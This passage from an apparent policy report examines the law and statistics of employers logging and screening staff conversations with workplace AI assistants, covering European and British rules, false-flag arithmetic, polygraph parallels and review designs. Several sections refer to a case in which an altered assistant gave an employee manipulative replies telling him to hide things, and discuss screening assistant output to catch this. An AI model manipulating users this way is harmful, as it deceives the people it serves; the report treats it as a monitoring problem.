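4. Could it have achieved its aim without opening the messages?
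5. What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results only for its stated aim?
6. Were there adequate safeguards, above all against reading content without prior warning?

The Convention binds governments, not companies, so employees can't sue an employer in Strasbourg. They sue in a national court, which has to consider these factors. British courts must take the judgment into account too, because the Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to the Convention in domestic law.

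The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient about secret monitoring when an employer has a specific suspicion. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it found no violation when a supermarket that had been losing stock secretly filmed its tills for ten days. But the tills were in a public place, and people expect much more privacy when they talk to an AI about their marriage.

### Two schemes for the Munich office

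Dana's company is considering two schemes. Under continuous reading, a language model would read every AI conversation each night and score each employee for grievance, distress and disloyalty. Analysts would then read the highest scorers' conversations. Under targeted review, software would check only audit metadata. If an engineer attached a restricted file from a project he doesn't work on, an analyst would open that one conversation.

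Protecting restricted designs is a legitimate purpose that fits targeted review well, and the GDPR's preamble specifically recognises network and information security as a legitimate purpose. "Finding disloyal staff" is too vague, because an employer could never tell when it had collected enough data. The ICO also warns employers not to monitor "just in case".

**Necessity.** The metadata shows that the engineer attached the file, but not why. The analyst needs the text to find out, unless a call to the engineer's manager would be enough. It is hard to argue that the company needs continuous reading at all, because nobody has shown that it works.

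Continuous reading is harder to justify as proportionate than targeted review because it exposes every employee's conversations, including those of people who have done nothing unusual, rather than one conversation after one event. It will also pick up special-category data every night. The company could reduce the intrusion by hiding names from the first reviewer, but the model would still have read everything. Because the search is aimed partly at distress, which often involves health, the company would also need an Article 9 condition for it.

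The company must tell staff about targeted review or continuous reading before it starts. For targeted review, it can explain in a few sentences which events lead an analyst to open a conversation. For continuous reading, it would have to disclose that software scores their mood, and staff would probably then move many of their conversations to their phones.

The company should complete a written impact assessment of both schemes before starting. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. Continuously reading employees' conversations could well pose such a risk.

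Targeted review would probably be lawful if the company kept it this narrow, but continuous reading probably would not. A 2017 decision by Germany's Federal Labour Court also suggests this. An employer had installed software that recorded all of a web developer's keystrokes and took regular screenshots. The court refused to let the employer use the results to justify dismissing him, because the employer had started the monitoring without a concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty.

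Screening only the assistant's messages, which might have protected Owen, falls between the two schemes. The software would process everyone's conversations, but its purpose would be to detect misconduct by the assistant. It is easier to argue that this screening is necessary, because metadata can't reveal a manipulative reply. The company would still need an impact assessment and a way to comply with Article 9, since the replies repeat personal details.

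A decision based on a lawful flag can still be unlawful. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A vendor's insider-risk score could count as one too if a company's managers simply follow it, even if a person signs the final decision.

### Fines for excessive monitoring

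Regulators have fined employers for monitoring staff, though the best-known cases don't involve AI conversations. In December 2023 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million over the scanners its warehouse staff carry. The system recorded idle time and flagged people who scanned items suspiciously fast. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE* lists breaches of the rules on limiting data collection, legal grounds, notice and security.

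Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut the fine to €15 million and found some of the real-time productivity tracking lawful, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The ruling shows that European law allows quite detailed monitoring when the employer can link it to running the business. But scanning speeds reveal far less about someone's private life than a month of conversations with an AI assistant.

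A smaller French case resembles UAM more closely. In December 2024 the CNIL fined a real-estate company €40,000 for constantly filming staff and using software that measured their inactivity and took regular screenshots. The company used the software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, notes that the CNIL took the company's small size and turnover into account when setting the fine, so the amount is a poor guide to what a large employer might face.

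The closest case to an archive of employees' private disclosures dates from 2020, when Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million. Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, partly drawn from informal chats. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes, and the practice came to light when a technical error briefly made them visible to the whole company. An archive of AI conversations could contain the same kinds of facts, in the employees' own words.

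All three employers were monitoring or managing ordinary staff, not looking for spies. A radar manufacturer could argue that it has a stronger reason to log conversations. That would help it show that the logging is necessary and proportionate, but it would not excuse failing to notify employees or failing to restrict access to the archive.

### Works councils and the Hamburg decision

If staff in Germany have elected a works council to represent them, their employer also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

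In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court considered how the rule applies to ChatGPT. A global medical-technology manufacturer had let staff use AI tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The company published guidelines on its intranet, and the works council sought a temporary injunction to stop staff using the tools and to make the company remove the guidelines.

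The court refused because it found no right to a say under the Works Constitution Act. LexBlog lists the relevant provisions as section 87(1), numbers 1, 6 and 7, which cover rules on conduct, monitoring technology and health protection. Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because staff used ChatGPT through a browser and their own accounts. OpenAI might record the conversations, but the employer couldn't read them.

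That reasoning suggests the opposite result for an enterprise account. A company with ChatGPT Enterprise can export its staff's conversations, so the software can be used to monitor them even if nobody uses the export. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) likewise describes the decision as concerning an employer that supplied no AI system of its own. The decision came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, so other courts need not follow it, but the Federal Labour Court's rulings on workplace software support the distinction. In 2022 that court held that introducing Microsoft Office 365 across a company required agreement with the central works council, partly because the software could be used to monitor staff.

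The Hamburg decision gives employers an incentive to leave staff on private accounts, which avoids a negotiation with the works council but puts company data where the security team can't see it. Supplying an enterprise account gives the company much better control of its data, but also gives the works council bargaining power over the logs.

A works council might agree to targeted review on condition that one of its members is present when an analyst opens a conversation. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. But in December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *K GmbH* that a works agreement on employee data must still meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that judges can review whether it does. A works council's agreement would therefore not make continuous reading lawful.

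### Emotions and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. Inferring emotions from written text is outside the ban, according to the law firm CMS. A model that scored Dana's messages for anger would probably not breach it, although it would very likely be illegal under California's AB 1883. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the text of the ban doesn't mention biometrics, so a judge could read the ban more broadly.

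The ban could still cover some monitoring tools. Freshfields points out that biometric data includes keystroke patterns, and that the Commission applies the ban to inferring intentions as well as emotions. UAM software could record what Dana typed without breaching the ban, but not use her typing rhythm to judge whether she was stressed. If she spoke to the assistant, analysing her tone of voice would raise the same problem.

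The safety exception offers a security team little help, because the Commission reads "safety" as protecting life and health, not property from theft or fraud. An employer might invoke it for a credible threat of violence, but not to search for people who might steal designs.

The AI Act's second set of rules covers "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of these includes AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, which fits a tool that scores staff from their conversations. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the employment category is broad under the draft, and adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of it. Cuatrecasas adds that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

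Not every tool in an insider-threat program falls into this category. A hand-written rule that detects the word "Restricted" may not count as AI under the act. An employer could reasonably argue that a model that screens only the assistant's replies monitors software rather than workers. Faegre Drinker also describes an exclusion in the draft for monitoring that other laws require, such as transaction logging under market-abuse rules.

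An employer using a high-risk system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before switching it on. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

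A company could therefore install a scoring tool in 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for years. But the GDPR already applies in full, which limits how much the delay matters for continuous reading of employees' conversations.

### What the British regulator expects

The ICO's guidance is more concrete than the statutes. Under its *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, employers who monitor emails and messages must carry out an impact assessment and should consider traffic data before content. Reading messages would be difficult to justify if network data would meet the purpose. The guidance covers workplace chat tools rather than AI assistants, but its reasons apply at least as strongly to assistants, since people confide in them.

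In one of its examples, a recruitment agency suspects staff of passing secrets to a competitor. It uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects, then targets any further monitoring at them. The Bristol office could do the same with audit metadata.

A ban on personal use doesn't fully justify opening personal messages, and an employer that tolerates some personal use can't rely on the ban. If everyone in a company's Bristol office asks the assistant about holidays and nobody objects, a tribunal will probably consider that practice as well as the handbook. Separate British interception rules let businesses record communications on their own systems for listed purposes, such as detecting crime or unauthorised use, if they have made reasonable efforts to inform users.

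Secret monitoring is possible only in exceptional circumstances. The ICO expects senior managers to authorise it after an impact assessment, and only if crime or gross misconduct is suspected and telling staff would spoil the investigation. They should keep it as short as possible and usually exclude communications that staff reasonably expect to be private.

### Changes since the 2025 data act

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made some of this monitoring easier. All its data-protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026, according to Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The ICO is still revising parts of its monitoring guidance to reflect the Act.

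The act created a new ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which include preventing crime and safeguarding national security. An employer relying on it doesn't have to balance its interests against the employee's, according to Mondaq. It must still show that the processing is necessary, and staff keep the right to object. The act mentions ordinary network security only as an example of a normal legitimate interest, so the balancing test still applies there.

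The ICO's *Crime condition* explains that monitoring under the crime ground must be more than useful and should be targeted and proportionate. Special-category data still needs its own condition. Opening one conversation after a restricted file appeared in it could qualify under the crime ground, because the employer would be investigating a possible theft. Because unhappiness isn't a crime, scoring every employee for it would be much harder to fit under that ground.

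The act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", and began consulting on draft guidance in March 2026. The act still bars significant decisions made solely by software if they rely on a recognised legitimate interest, so employers can't combine the two relaxations. A manager who used the crime ground to read an employee's conversation would have to decide herself whether to dismiss the employee.

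### Where national-security exemptions apply

An intelligence agency has much more freedom to monitor its employees than a company that builds radars for the military. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the GDPR doesn't cover activities outside EU law. German law therefore governs how Germany's foreign intelligence service monitors its own officers to protect its secrets. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights still applies, so the agency needs a clear legal basis and can't go beyond what is necessary in a democratic society.

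Having secrets to protect doesn't exempt a contractor from EU law. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law applied to telecoms companies that a government had ordered to pass data to its intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. The Munich office should therefore assume that the GDPR covers its logs. National law can limit certain rights, such as an employee's right to see her file, for security or defence, but the company would have to identify the law that does so.

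Under the GDPR, a "legal obligation" has to come from EU or member-state law, so an American regulation or contract requiring insider-threat monitoring, such as the Pentagon's, doesn't count. In Britain, the ICO warns that a company can't justify monitoring workers solely because a customer makes it a condition of business. The company could cite the customer's requirement as evidence of a security need, but it would still have to show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate.

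Britain similarly distinguishes between agencies and contractors. Its intelligence services follow a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018, according to the ICO's *National security, public security and defence condition*. A contractor follows the UK GDPR, though it may be able to use the new national-security ground if monitoring is a reasonable way to protect security and nothing less intrusive would work. A separate exemption can waive some duties, such as giving notice, where national security requires it, but monitoring still needs a legal ground.

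The AI Act is more lenient towards contractors. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A tool that screened only staff working on a classified military radar might be excluded. The tool would lose the exclusion if the company also used it on the team that builds weather radars for airports.

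## How many harmless conversations analysts would have to review

Insiders who mean harm are rare and harmless conversations are very common, so even accurate software for screening employees' AI conversations will mostly flag harmless ones. The share of flags that are false depends on the base rate (the share of all conversations that indicate a threat), the share of those conversations the software detects, and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it flags).

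### How much people use AI at work

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, had more than two million users in one week in September 2026, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That count is uncertain because a day earlier, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quoted another official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had ever used it. About half a million of them seemed to use AI nearly every day.

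Most users don't seem to send many prompts. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May. That is about 44 prompts per user since the December launch, or roughly two a week, though many users had presumably joined late. Even so, software that wrongly flagged one prompt in a thousand would have produced 57,000 false flags in under six months.

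The amount of text is likely to grow. The Pentagon's digital and AI office counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the portal by late June (CDAO 2026). Agents carry out long tasks and leave long records. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) found that companies' ChatGPT message volume had grown eightfold in a year. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that by June 2026 its agent product, Codex, was producing 64 per cent of the text that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

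Early-career staff also use ChatGPT more than executives, sending 13 more messages a week six months after their company adopts it. Over 44 working weeks that is 572 extra messages, so a rule with the same error rate for everyone would wrongly flag junior staff more often.

### One year at a large company

Suppose Dana's radar manufacturer belongs to a group with 100,000 staff, who each have five conversations a day with the company's assistant. That rate is well above the average on GenAI.mil, and all the inputs below are also assumptions.

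| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Staff | 100,000 |
| Conversations per person | 5 on each of 220 working days |
| Insiders planning harm | 5 |
| Telling conversations per insider | 20 a year |
| Share of telling conversations detected | 80 per cent |
| False-positive rate | 0.1 per cent |
| Time to read one flagged conversation | 10 minutes |
| One analyst's working year | 1,650 hours |

The staff hold 100,000 × 5 × 220 = 110 million conversations a year. The insiders hold 5 × 20 = 100 of the telling ones, and the software detects 80. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless conversations, which comes to about 110,000. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore

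80 / (80 + 110,000) ≈ 0.0007

or one true flag in every 1,376. The same calculation works for any group if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 100 in 110 million, or less than one in a million. When *b* is that small, the harmless conversations far outnumber the others unless *f* is also tiny.

Reading 110,080 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 18,300 hours, a full year's work for eleven analysts. Each analyst would read 45 a day. Roughly every six weeks, one would be a true flag, which the analyst would have to recognise after more than a thousand false alarms.

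Lighter use of the assistant wouldn't necessarily improve these odds. At one conversation a day, false flags would fall to 22,000, which would save a lot of reading. But if the insiders also wrote a fifth as much, true flags would fall to 16 and precision would stay the same. The calculation also assumes that insiders have all their revealing conversations on the company's assistant. If only 30 per cent took place there, as in the earlier coverage example, the original level of use would produce 24 true flags, about one in 4,600.

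### Counting people instead of conversations

A program could instead give each person a single result for the year. Suppose the software flags 80 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It then flags four of the five insiders and about 1,000 harmless people, so one flagged person in 251 is an insider. Dana, with her mortgage arrears and her questions about competitors, could easily be among the harmless people flagged.

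This list is shorter, but its errors are more serious because each entry now casts suspicion on a named colleague. If the company wanted at least one in ten flagged people to be an insider, a list with four insiders could include at most 36 of the 99,995 harmless people, a false-positive rate of about 0.036 per cent. The software would have to wrongly flag about 28 times fewer harmless staff while still catching four in five insiders.

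The target is far harder to meet for single conversations. If there are 80 true flags, there can be only 720 false ones among 110 million conversations, or about one in 153,000.

### How rare insiders are

Five insiders among 100,000 staff is one in 20,000, which is probably higher than the real rate for espionage. Herbig's 209 cases over 69 years average about three a year, and some of those people never held a clearance. Roughly four million people hold US security clearances, so the known cases amount to fewer than one a year per million holders.

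Known cases undercount the real ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a body that advises the US government on science, allowed for ten times as many major threats as the press had reported and still described the rate as very low. At that higher rate, 100,000 clearance holders would produce a new spy less than once a year. Some spies stay active for years, so five at once is not an absurd assumption. If there were only one, precision would fall to about one correct flag in 6,900.

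The review also cites the FBI, which had caught one major spy, Robert Hanssen, among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Counting others, such as Earl Pitts, an agent convicted in 1997, would raise the rate, but it would still be tiny.

The National Research Council notes that telling secrets to someone unauthorised is probably far more common than espionage or sabotage. Suppose 2 per cent of the group's staff carelessly paste restricted material into an AI at least once a year. That is a cautious guess, given that 48 per cent of AI users in the Melbourne survey had put company information into public tools. Software with the same 80 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 1,600 people who had done it and 980 who hadn't. Precision would be 62 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for the search for insiders, because carelessness is so much more common.

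### How many people would trip a search for distress

Software that searches for distress can also correctly detect it in someone who poses no threat. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often signs of serious trouble appear in ChatGPT conversations. The last column applies its weekly rates to 100,000 people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per 100,000 in a week |
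|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 70 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 150 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 150 |

The message rate for suicide covers somewhat more than the user rate, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The categories also overlap, so the total would be somewhat under 370 people in any week. The total over a year would be much higher, unless the same people showed the signs every week.

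Employees may well confide less in a company assistant than the public does in ChatGPT, so the number could be much smaller. But these signs are severe, and ordinary unhappiness about a divorce or a bad manager is far more common. It is also closer to what insider-threat programs list as an indicator.

Together, the three kinds of sign appear in at most 0.09 per cent of messages. Even a perfect detector of severe distress could therefore flag close to one message in a thousand. That is almost the false-positive rate in the worked example, and nearly all of the people flagged would be no threat to their employer. Some would urgently need help, which is a reason for an assistant to offer it, but a counter-espionage team seems the wrong group to alert.

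OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because with events this rare a small difference in measurement can move the result a lot.

### What the polygraph shows

Several US government agencies have faced the same problem with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. They use it to screen staff who aren't suspected of anything. The National Research Council calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The council thought real polygraph screening would score below 0.90.

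| Screen | People flagged | Spies or insiders found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 1,606 | 8 of 10 | 0.5 per cent |
| Polygraph, set to avoid false alarms | 41 | 2 of 10 | 4.9 per cent |
| AI conversations, from the example above | 1,004 | 4 of 5 | 0.4 per cent |

The AI screen in the example is much more accurate than this polygraph, with an accuracy index that would be about 0.99 under the council's simple statistical model. Its precision is still slightly lower than the polygraph's, because insiders are twenty times rarer in the example than spies are in the council's. The council also found, across its calculations, that the base rate mattered more than either the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it.

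In the second row, the agency's stricter threshold eliminates nearly all the false alarms, but eight of the ten spies pass. The AI screen has the same trade-off. Under the same model, the company could reach 10 per cent precision just by raising the threshold, but it would then flag about fifteen harmless people and find only one or two of the five insiders.

In practice, agencies seem to have chosen fewer false alarms. The Pentagon reported that 290 of 8,784 people given counterintelligence polygraphs, about 3 per cent, showed significant responses or gave substantive information. An insider-threat hub whose two analysts could read about 19,800 flagged conversations a year would probably do much the same, tightening its rules until the analysts could read every conversation flagged.

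An employer could then easily read too much into a clean record. The council met officials who believed that anyone who passed a polygraph was "cleared", but the council thought Hanssen could have passed several. In the AI example, one of the roughly 99,000 people the software doesn't flag is an insider. That is lower than the original rate of one in 20,000, but it is little reason to relax any other precaution.

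Polygraph screening may still deter some people and persuade others to confess, regardless of its accuracy. The council thought this likely but was struck by how little research there was on it. Logging could have a similar effect, in which case the argument for logging would depend on what staff believe about the software.

### How accurate current classifiers are

Nobody seems to have published a false-positive rate for software that searches AI conversations for insider threats. In discussing its own detectors for unsafe conversations, OpenAI gives no error rates but says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of those conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

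The closest measurements come from filters that stop people getting dangerous help from AI. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a filter aimed mainly at chemical weapons and found that it would refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of requests in ordinary traffic. A successor published in 2026 lowered the refusal rate to 0.05 per cent. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so these are not exactly false-positive rates. Applied to the 110 million conversations, these rates would produce about 418,000 and 55,000 flags, compared with 110,000 in the example.

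Those filters' task is easier because a request for a nerve-agent recipe is usually recognisable from the words, and the developers can write thousands of test cases. Grievance and divided loyalty are much vaguer. A rule that flagged 1 per cent of conversations would produce 1.1 million flags a year. Shaw and colleagues found risk signs in the Enron emails at about four times that rate.

An employer would also struggle to check a vendor's accuracy claims. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool wrongly flags no more than 0.036 per cent of harmless people, it would have to run the tool on about 8,300 people it knew to be harmless and get no flags. For the conversation target of one in 153,000, it would need about 460,000 harmless conversations with no flags. The detection rate is even harder to check, because a company with five insiders a year, most of them unidentified, has almost no known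 cases to test on.

People have to supply the right answers for such a test, and their judgements aren't consistent enough either. OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's answers in serious mental-health conversations agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They were judging the answers rather than the users, but analysts judging whether a colleague sounds disloyal probably wouldn't agree more often.

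### Why repeated conversations help less than they should

Counting flags per employee could, however, spare analysts much of this review. Each insider in the example has 20 suspicious conversations, of which the software should catch about 16. A harmless employee has 1,100 conversations a year and, at a 0.1 per cent error rate, should get only about one false flag. A program could therefore pick out the insiders by ignoring anyone with fewer than ten flags.

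If every error were independent of the others, about two-thirds of harmless staff would get at least one flag in the year, but each person's chance of reaching ten would be less than one in a million. Across 100,000 people, the program would probably single out all five insiders and nobody else.

False flags aren't independent, because the same people keep writing the same kinds of thing. The company's own security testers ask every day how somebody might steal files. A personnel officer pastes in many complaints. Someone with depression may mention it each evening for months. If half of the 110,000 false flags were spread evenly across 1,000 people like these, each person would have 55 flags, more than three times as many as an insider, and all of them would cross a threshold of ten.

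Misses also cluster by person. If one of the five insiders writes in careful, neutral language, the software will probably miss all 20 of that person's conversations rather than four of them. The program is then left with four insiders and 1,000 harmless people, as in the per-person example. Real errors would presumably fall somewhere between complete clustering and complete independence, and a company could find out where by checking how its false flags are distributed across employees.

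The company could also correct for some of the clustering. OpenAI found that workers at the 95th percentile of use send six times as many messages as the median worker, so they would collect more false flags. The company could account for this by comparing each person's flags with their total use. It could also exempt its security testers from rules about stealing files, though that would exempt a tester who meant to steal some.

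Reading conversations together can reveal things that a count of flags would miss. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless until someone reads them alongside an earlier conversation. OpenAI has a model write short notes on earlier warning signs for use in rare, serious cases, and keeps the notes for a limited time. In tests, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note does little harm if it only makes ChatGPT more cautious with a user, but in an insider-threat file it could start an inquiry.

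### Combining signals and searching fewer people

An employer can also require evidence from a second source. Suppose the hub checks the 1,004 flagged people for unusual downloads, which it finds for 80 per cent of insiders and 5 per cent of harmless staff. If the two signals are independent, about 3.2 insiders and 50 harmless people remain, and precision rises from 0.4 to 6 per cent. A third signal of the same quality would raise precision to about 51 per cent, but only about 2.6 of the five insiders would still be flagged, because each check misses some.

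Here too, the result depends on the two checks' false alarms being independent. An engineer working until midnight to meet a deadline may both complain to the assistant and download a lot of files. If 20 per cent of the harmless people flagged for their conversations had unusual downloads, instead of 5 per cent, the second check would leave 200 of them flagged, and precision would be 1.6 per cent.

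A program that flagged people on either signal would catch 4.8 of the five insiders on average, but it would also flag nearly 6,000 harmless people. Vendors who advertise that their tools combine many sources should therefore explain whether each new source shortens or lengthens the list of people flagged.

Searching fewer people would also reduce the total number of false alarms. The US Energy Department cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. But the National Research Council points out that screening a smaller group doesn't by itself make any one positive result more likely to be true.

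Suppose the radar group screens only the 5,000 staff with the most sensitive access. If insiders are no more common there than elsewhere, it will flag about 50 harmless people and usually no insiders, and precision will stay at 0.4 per cent. If all five insiders are in that group, it will flag 54 people, four of them insiders, and precision will rise to 7 per cent. Screening a smaller group raises precision only if insiders are more common in it. Sensitive access may be a poor guide to who is an insider, although it is a good guide to how much damage an insider could do.

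A flag is much more likely to be correct when investigators are searching a small group after a leak. Suppose only 20 people opened the leaked document and one of them passed it on. With the same 80 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-positive rate, a flag from the software would be correct about four times in five. The council's figures for the polygraph follow the same pattern. When half of those tested are guilty, about 81 per cent of the people flagged by one hypothetical test are guilty, but that falls to 0.4 per cent when only one in 1,000 is guilty.

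### Whether language models make the problem go away

Language models can read the 110,000 flagged conversations at little cost, so a supporter of logging would be right to object that the reading doesn't require eleven analysts. Suppose a second, more careful model dismisses 95 per cent of the false flags and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones. Analysts would then have 5,572 flagged conversations to read, of which 72, or one in 77, would be true flags. Reading them all would take one analyst a little over half a year.

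The 95 per cent figure is optimistic if the second model sees only the same text, because closer reading can't reveal the intent behind a question as ambiguous as Dana's about competitors. The second model will do best at correcting the first model's obvious mistakes, such as flagging a plot summary for a spy novel.

Somebody has to look outside the log to resolve the rest. If checking a personnel file and calling a manager take two hours per flag, the 5,572 flags need about 11,100 hours, or nearly seven analysts. Much of the work is now investigating rather than reading. An AI agent could do some of this cheaply and without telling anyone, such as checking whether an engineer belongs to the project whose files she mentioned. But to clear a thousand innocent people suspected of holding a grievance, it would have to search their personnel files, including disciplinary records and pay garnishments.

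The check also has to be able to clear someone. Doctors can screen for rare cancers with a mediocre test because a biopsy can usually settle the matter afterwards. The National Research Council found no equivalent for the polygraph. When an employee pastes a file, a hub can establish whether the file was restricted and whether the employee had permission, but it has no similar way to check for disloyalty. Dana can't prove that she will never sell a design, and an analyst who is nervous about closing the case may leave it open.

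That has happened with polygraphs. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years. The commission under William Webster that reviewed FBI security after Hanssen's arrest called the effect on morale "devastating". The CIA's examiners already had the results but couldn't decide what they meant, so reading them faster wouldn't have helped the officers.

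False flags do much less harm when the suspect is the assistant. If software screened all 110 million conversations for replies that tell employees to hide things, and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, analysts would have 1,100 false alarms a year, or five a working day. For each one, they would check the assistant's instructions and perhaps ask the employee what was going on, without treating the employee as a suspect. If someone had altered the assistant, as in Owen's case, it would probably be giving similar advice to many other people, so true flags would no longer be rare.

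## How to review flagged conversations with limited intrusion

Nearly every flag in a search for insider threats will point to someone who has done nothing wrong. How much the review intrudes on these people depends on how much text the software searches, how much of it a reviewer reads, and when the reviewer learns whose text it is.

### Four designs

The radar group with 100,000 staff could keep none of the text from its employees' AI conversations, keep it but open it only for an existing case, have software screen it and analysts review what the software flags, or have analysts read it routinely.

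| Design | What it can catch | What it exposes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No content logging | Restricted files that staff attach to a chat | Users, times and file names | Little analyst time, but no transcript after a leak |
| Logs opened only for an existing case | How a leak happened, and whom an altered assistant misled | Conversations of the people in the case, or everyone's if the archive leaks | Storage and strict control of access |
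| Automatic screening with human review | Restricted text in prompts, some preparation, some manipulative replies | Everyone's text to software, flagged conversations to analysts | About eleven analysts to read the flags in the earlier example, fewer if a second model filters them |
| Continuous reading by analysts | Potentially anything in the text, including slow changes | Everyone's conversations to colleagues | About 11,000 analysts |

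If the group kept no conversation text, it would still have audit metadata and tools that check outgoing files, which would catch many careless uploads. But it would lose the only record of what the compromised assistant told Owen. It would also have to shorten the provider's retention period, since some providers keep chats indefinitely by default.

A rule that analysts may open logs only for a case works if the company first defines what counts as a case, such as a leaked document or a colleague's report. Otherwise an analyst who is curious about someone can open a case just to read that person's log.

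Reading employees' conversations continuously is barely possible. At ten minutes per conversation, one analyst could keep up with about nine employees. The group could do this for a few people at most, and if it chose them because it already suspected them, it would already be investigating a case.

### A search that starts with a leak

An employer that waits for a specific incident before investigating may still search everyone's messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, for example, OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company's internal affairs into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The tool looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

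The evidence is weak. The Decoder was summarising a February 2026 story in The Information, a technology news site, and that story relied on one unnamed person. It is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. The report also doesn't mention employees' own conversations with ChatGPT, so it isn't an example of an employer searching AI chats.

The method resembles the one investigators used in the Brinksman case. But if the leaker heard the news in a meeting, everyone on the tool's list could be innocent. Investigators might also get much the same list from access records, without having a model read the whole company's messages.

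### Patterns without names

A company may want to know only how its staff use AI. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built to answer this kind of question about Claude's users. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The tool drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

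Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio at $48.81. At that price, the radar group could analyse its 110 million conversations a year for about $54,000. In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

The group might learn that hundreds of engineers paste in test results to make tables, and then give them an approved tool for it. The group would be very unlikely to find a spy this way, because Clio isn't useful for identifying rare behaviour. It might do better at finding a compromised assistant that had misled many people. Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of accounts whose conversations looked suspicious only as a group, including one that produced search-engine spam.

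For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see those results. An employer that promises to look only at aggregate patterns should therefore say who could make exceptions and when.

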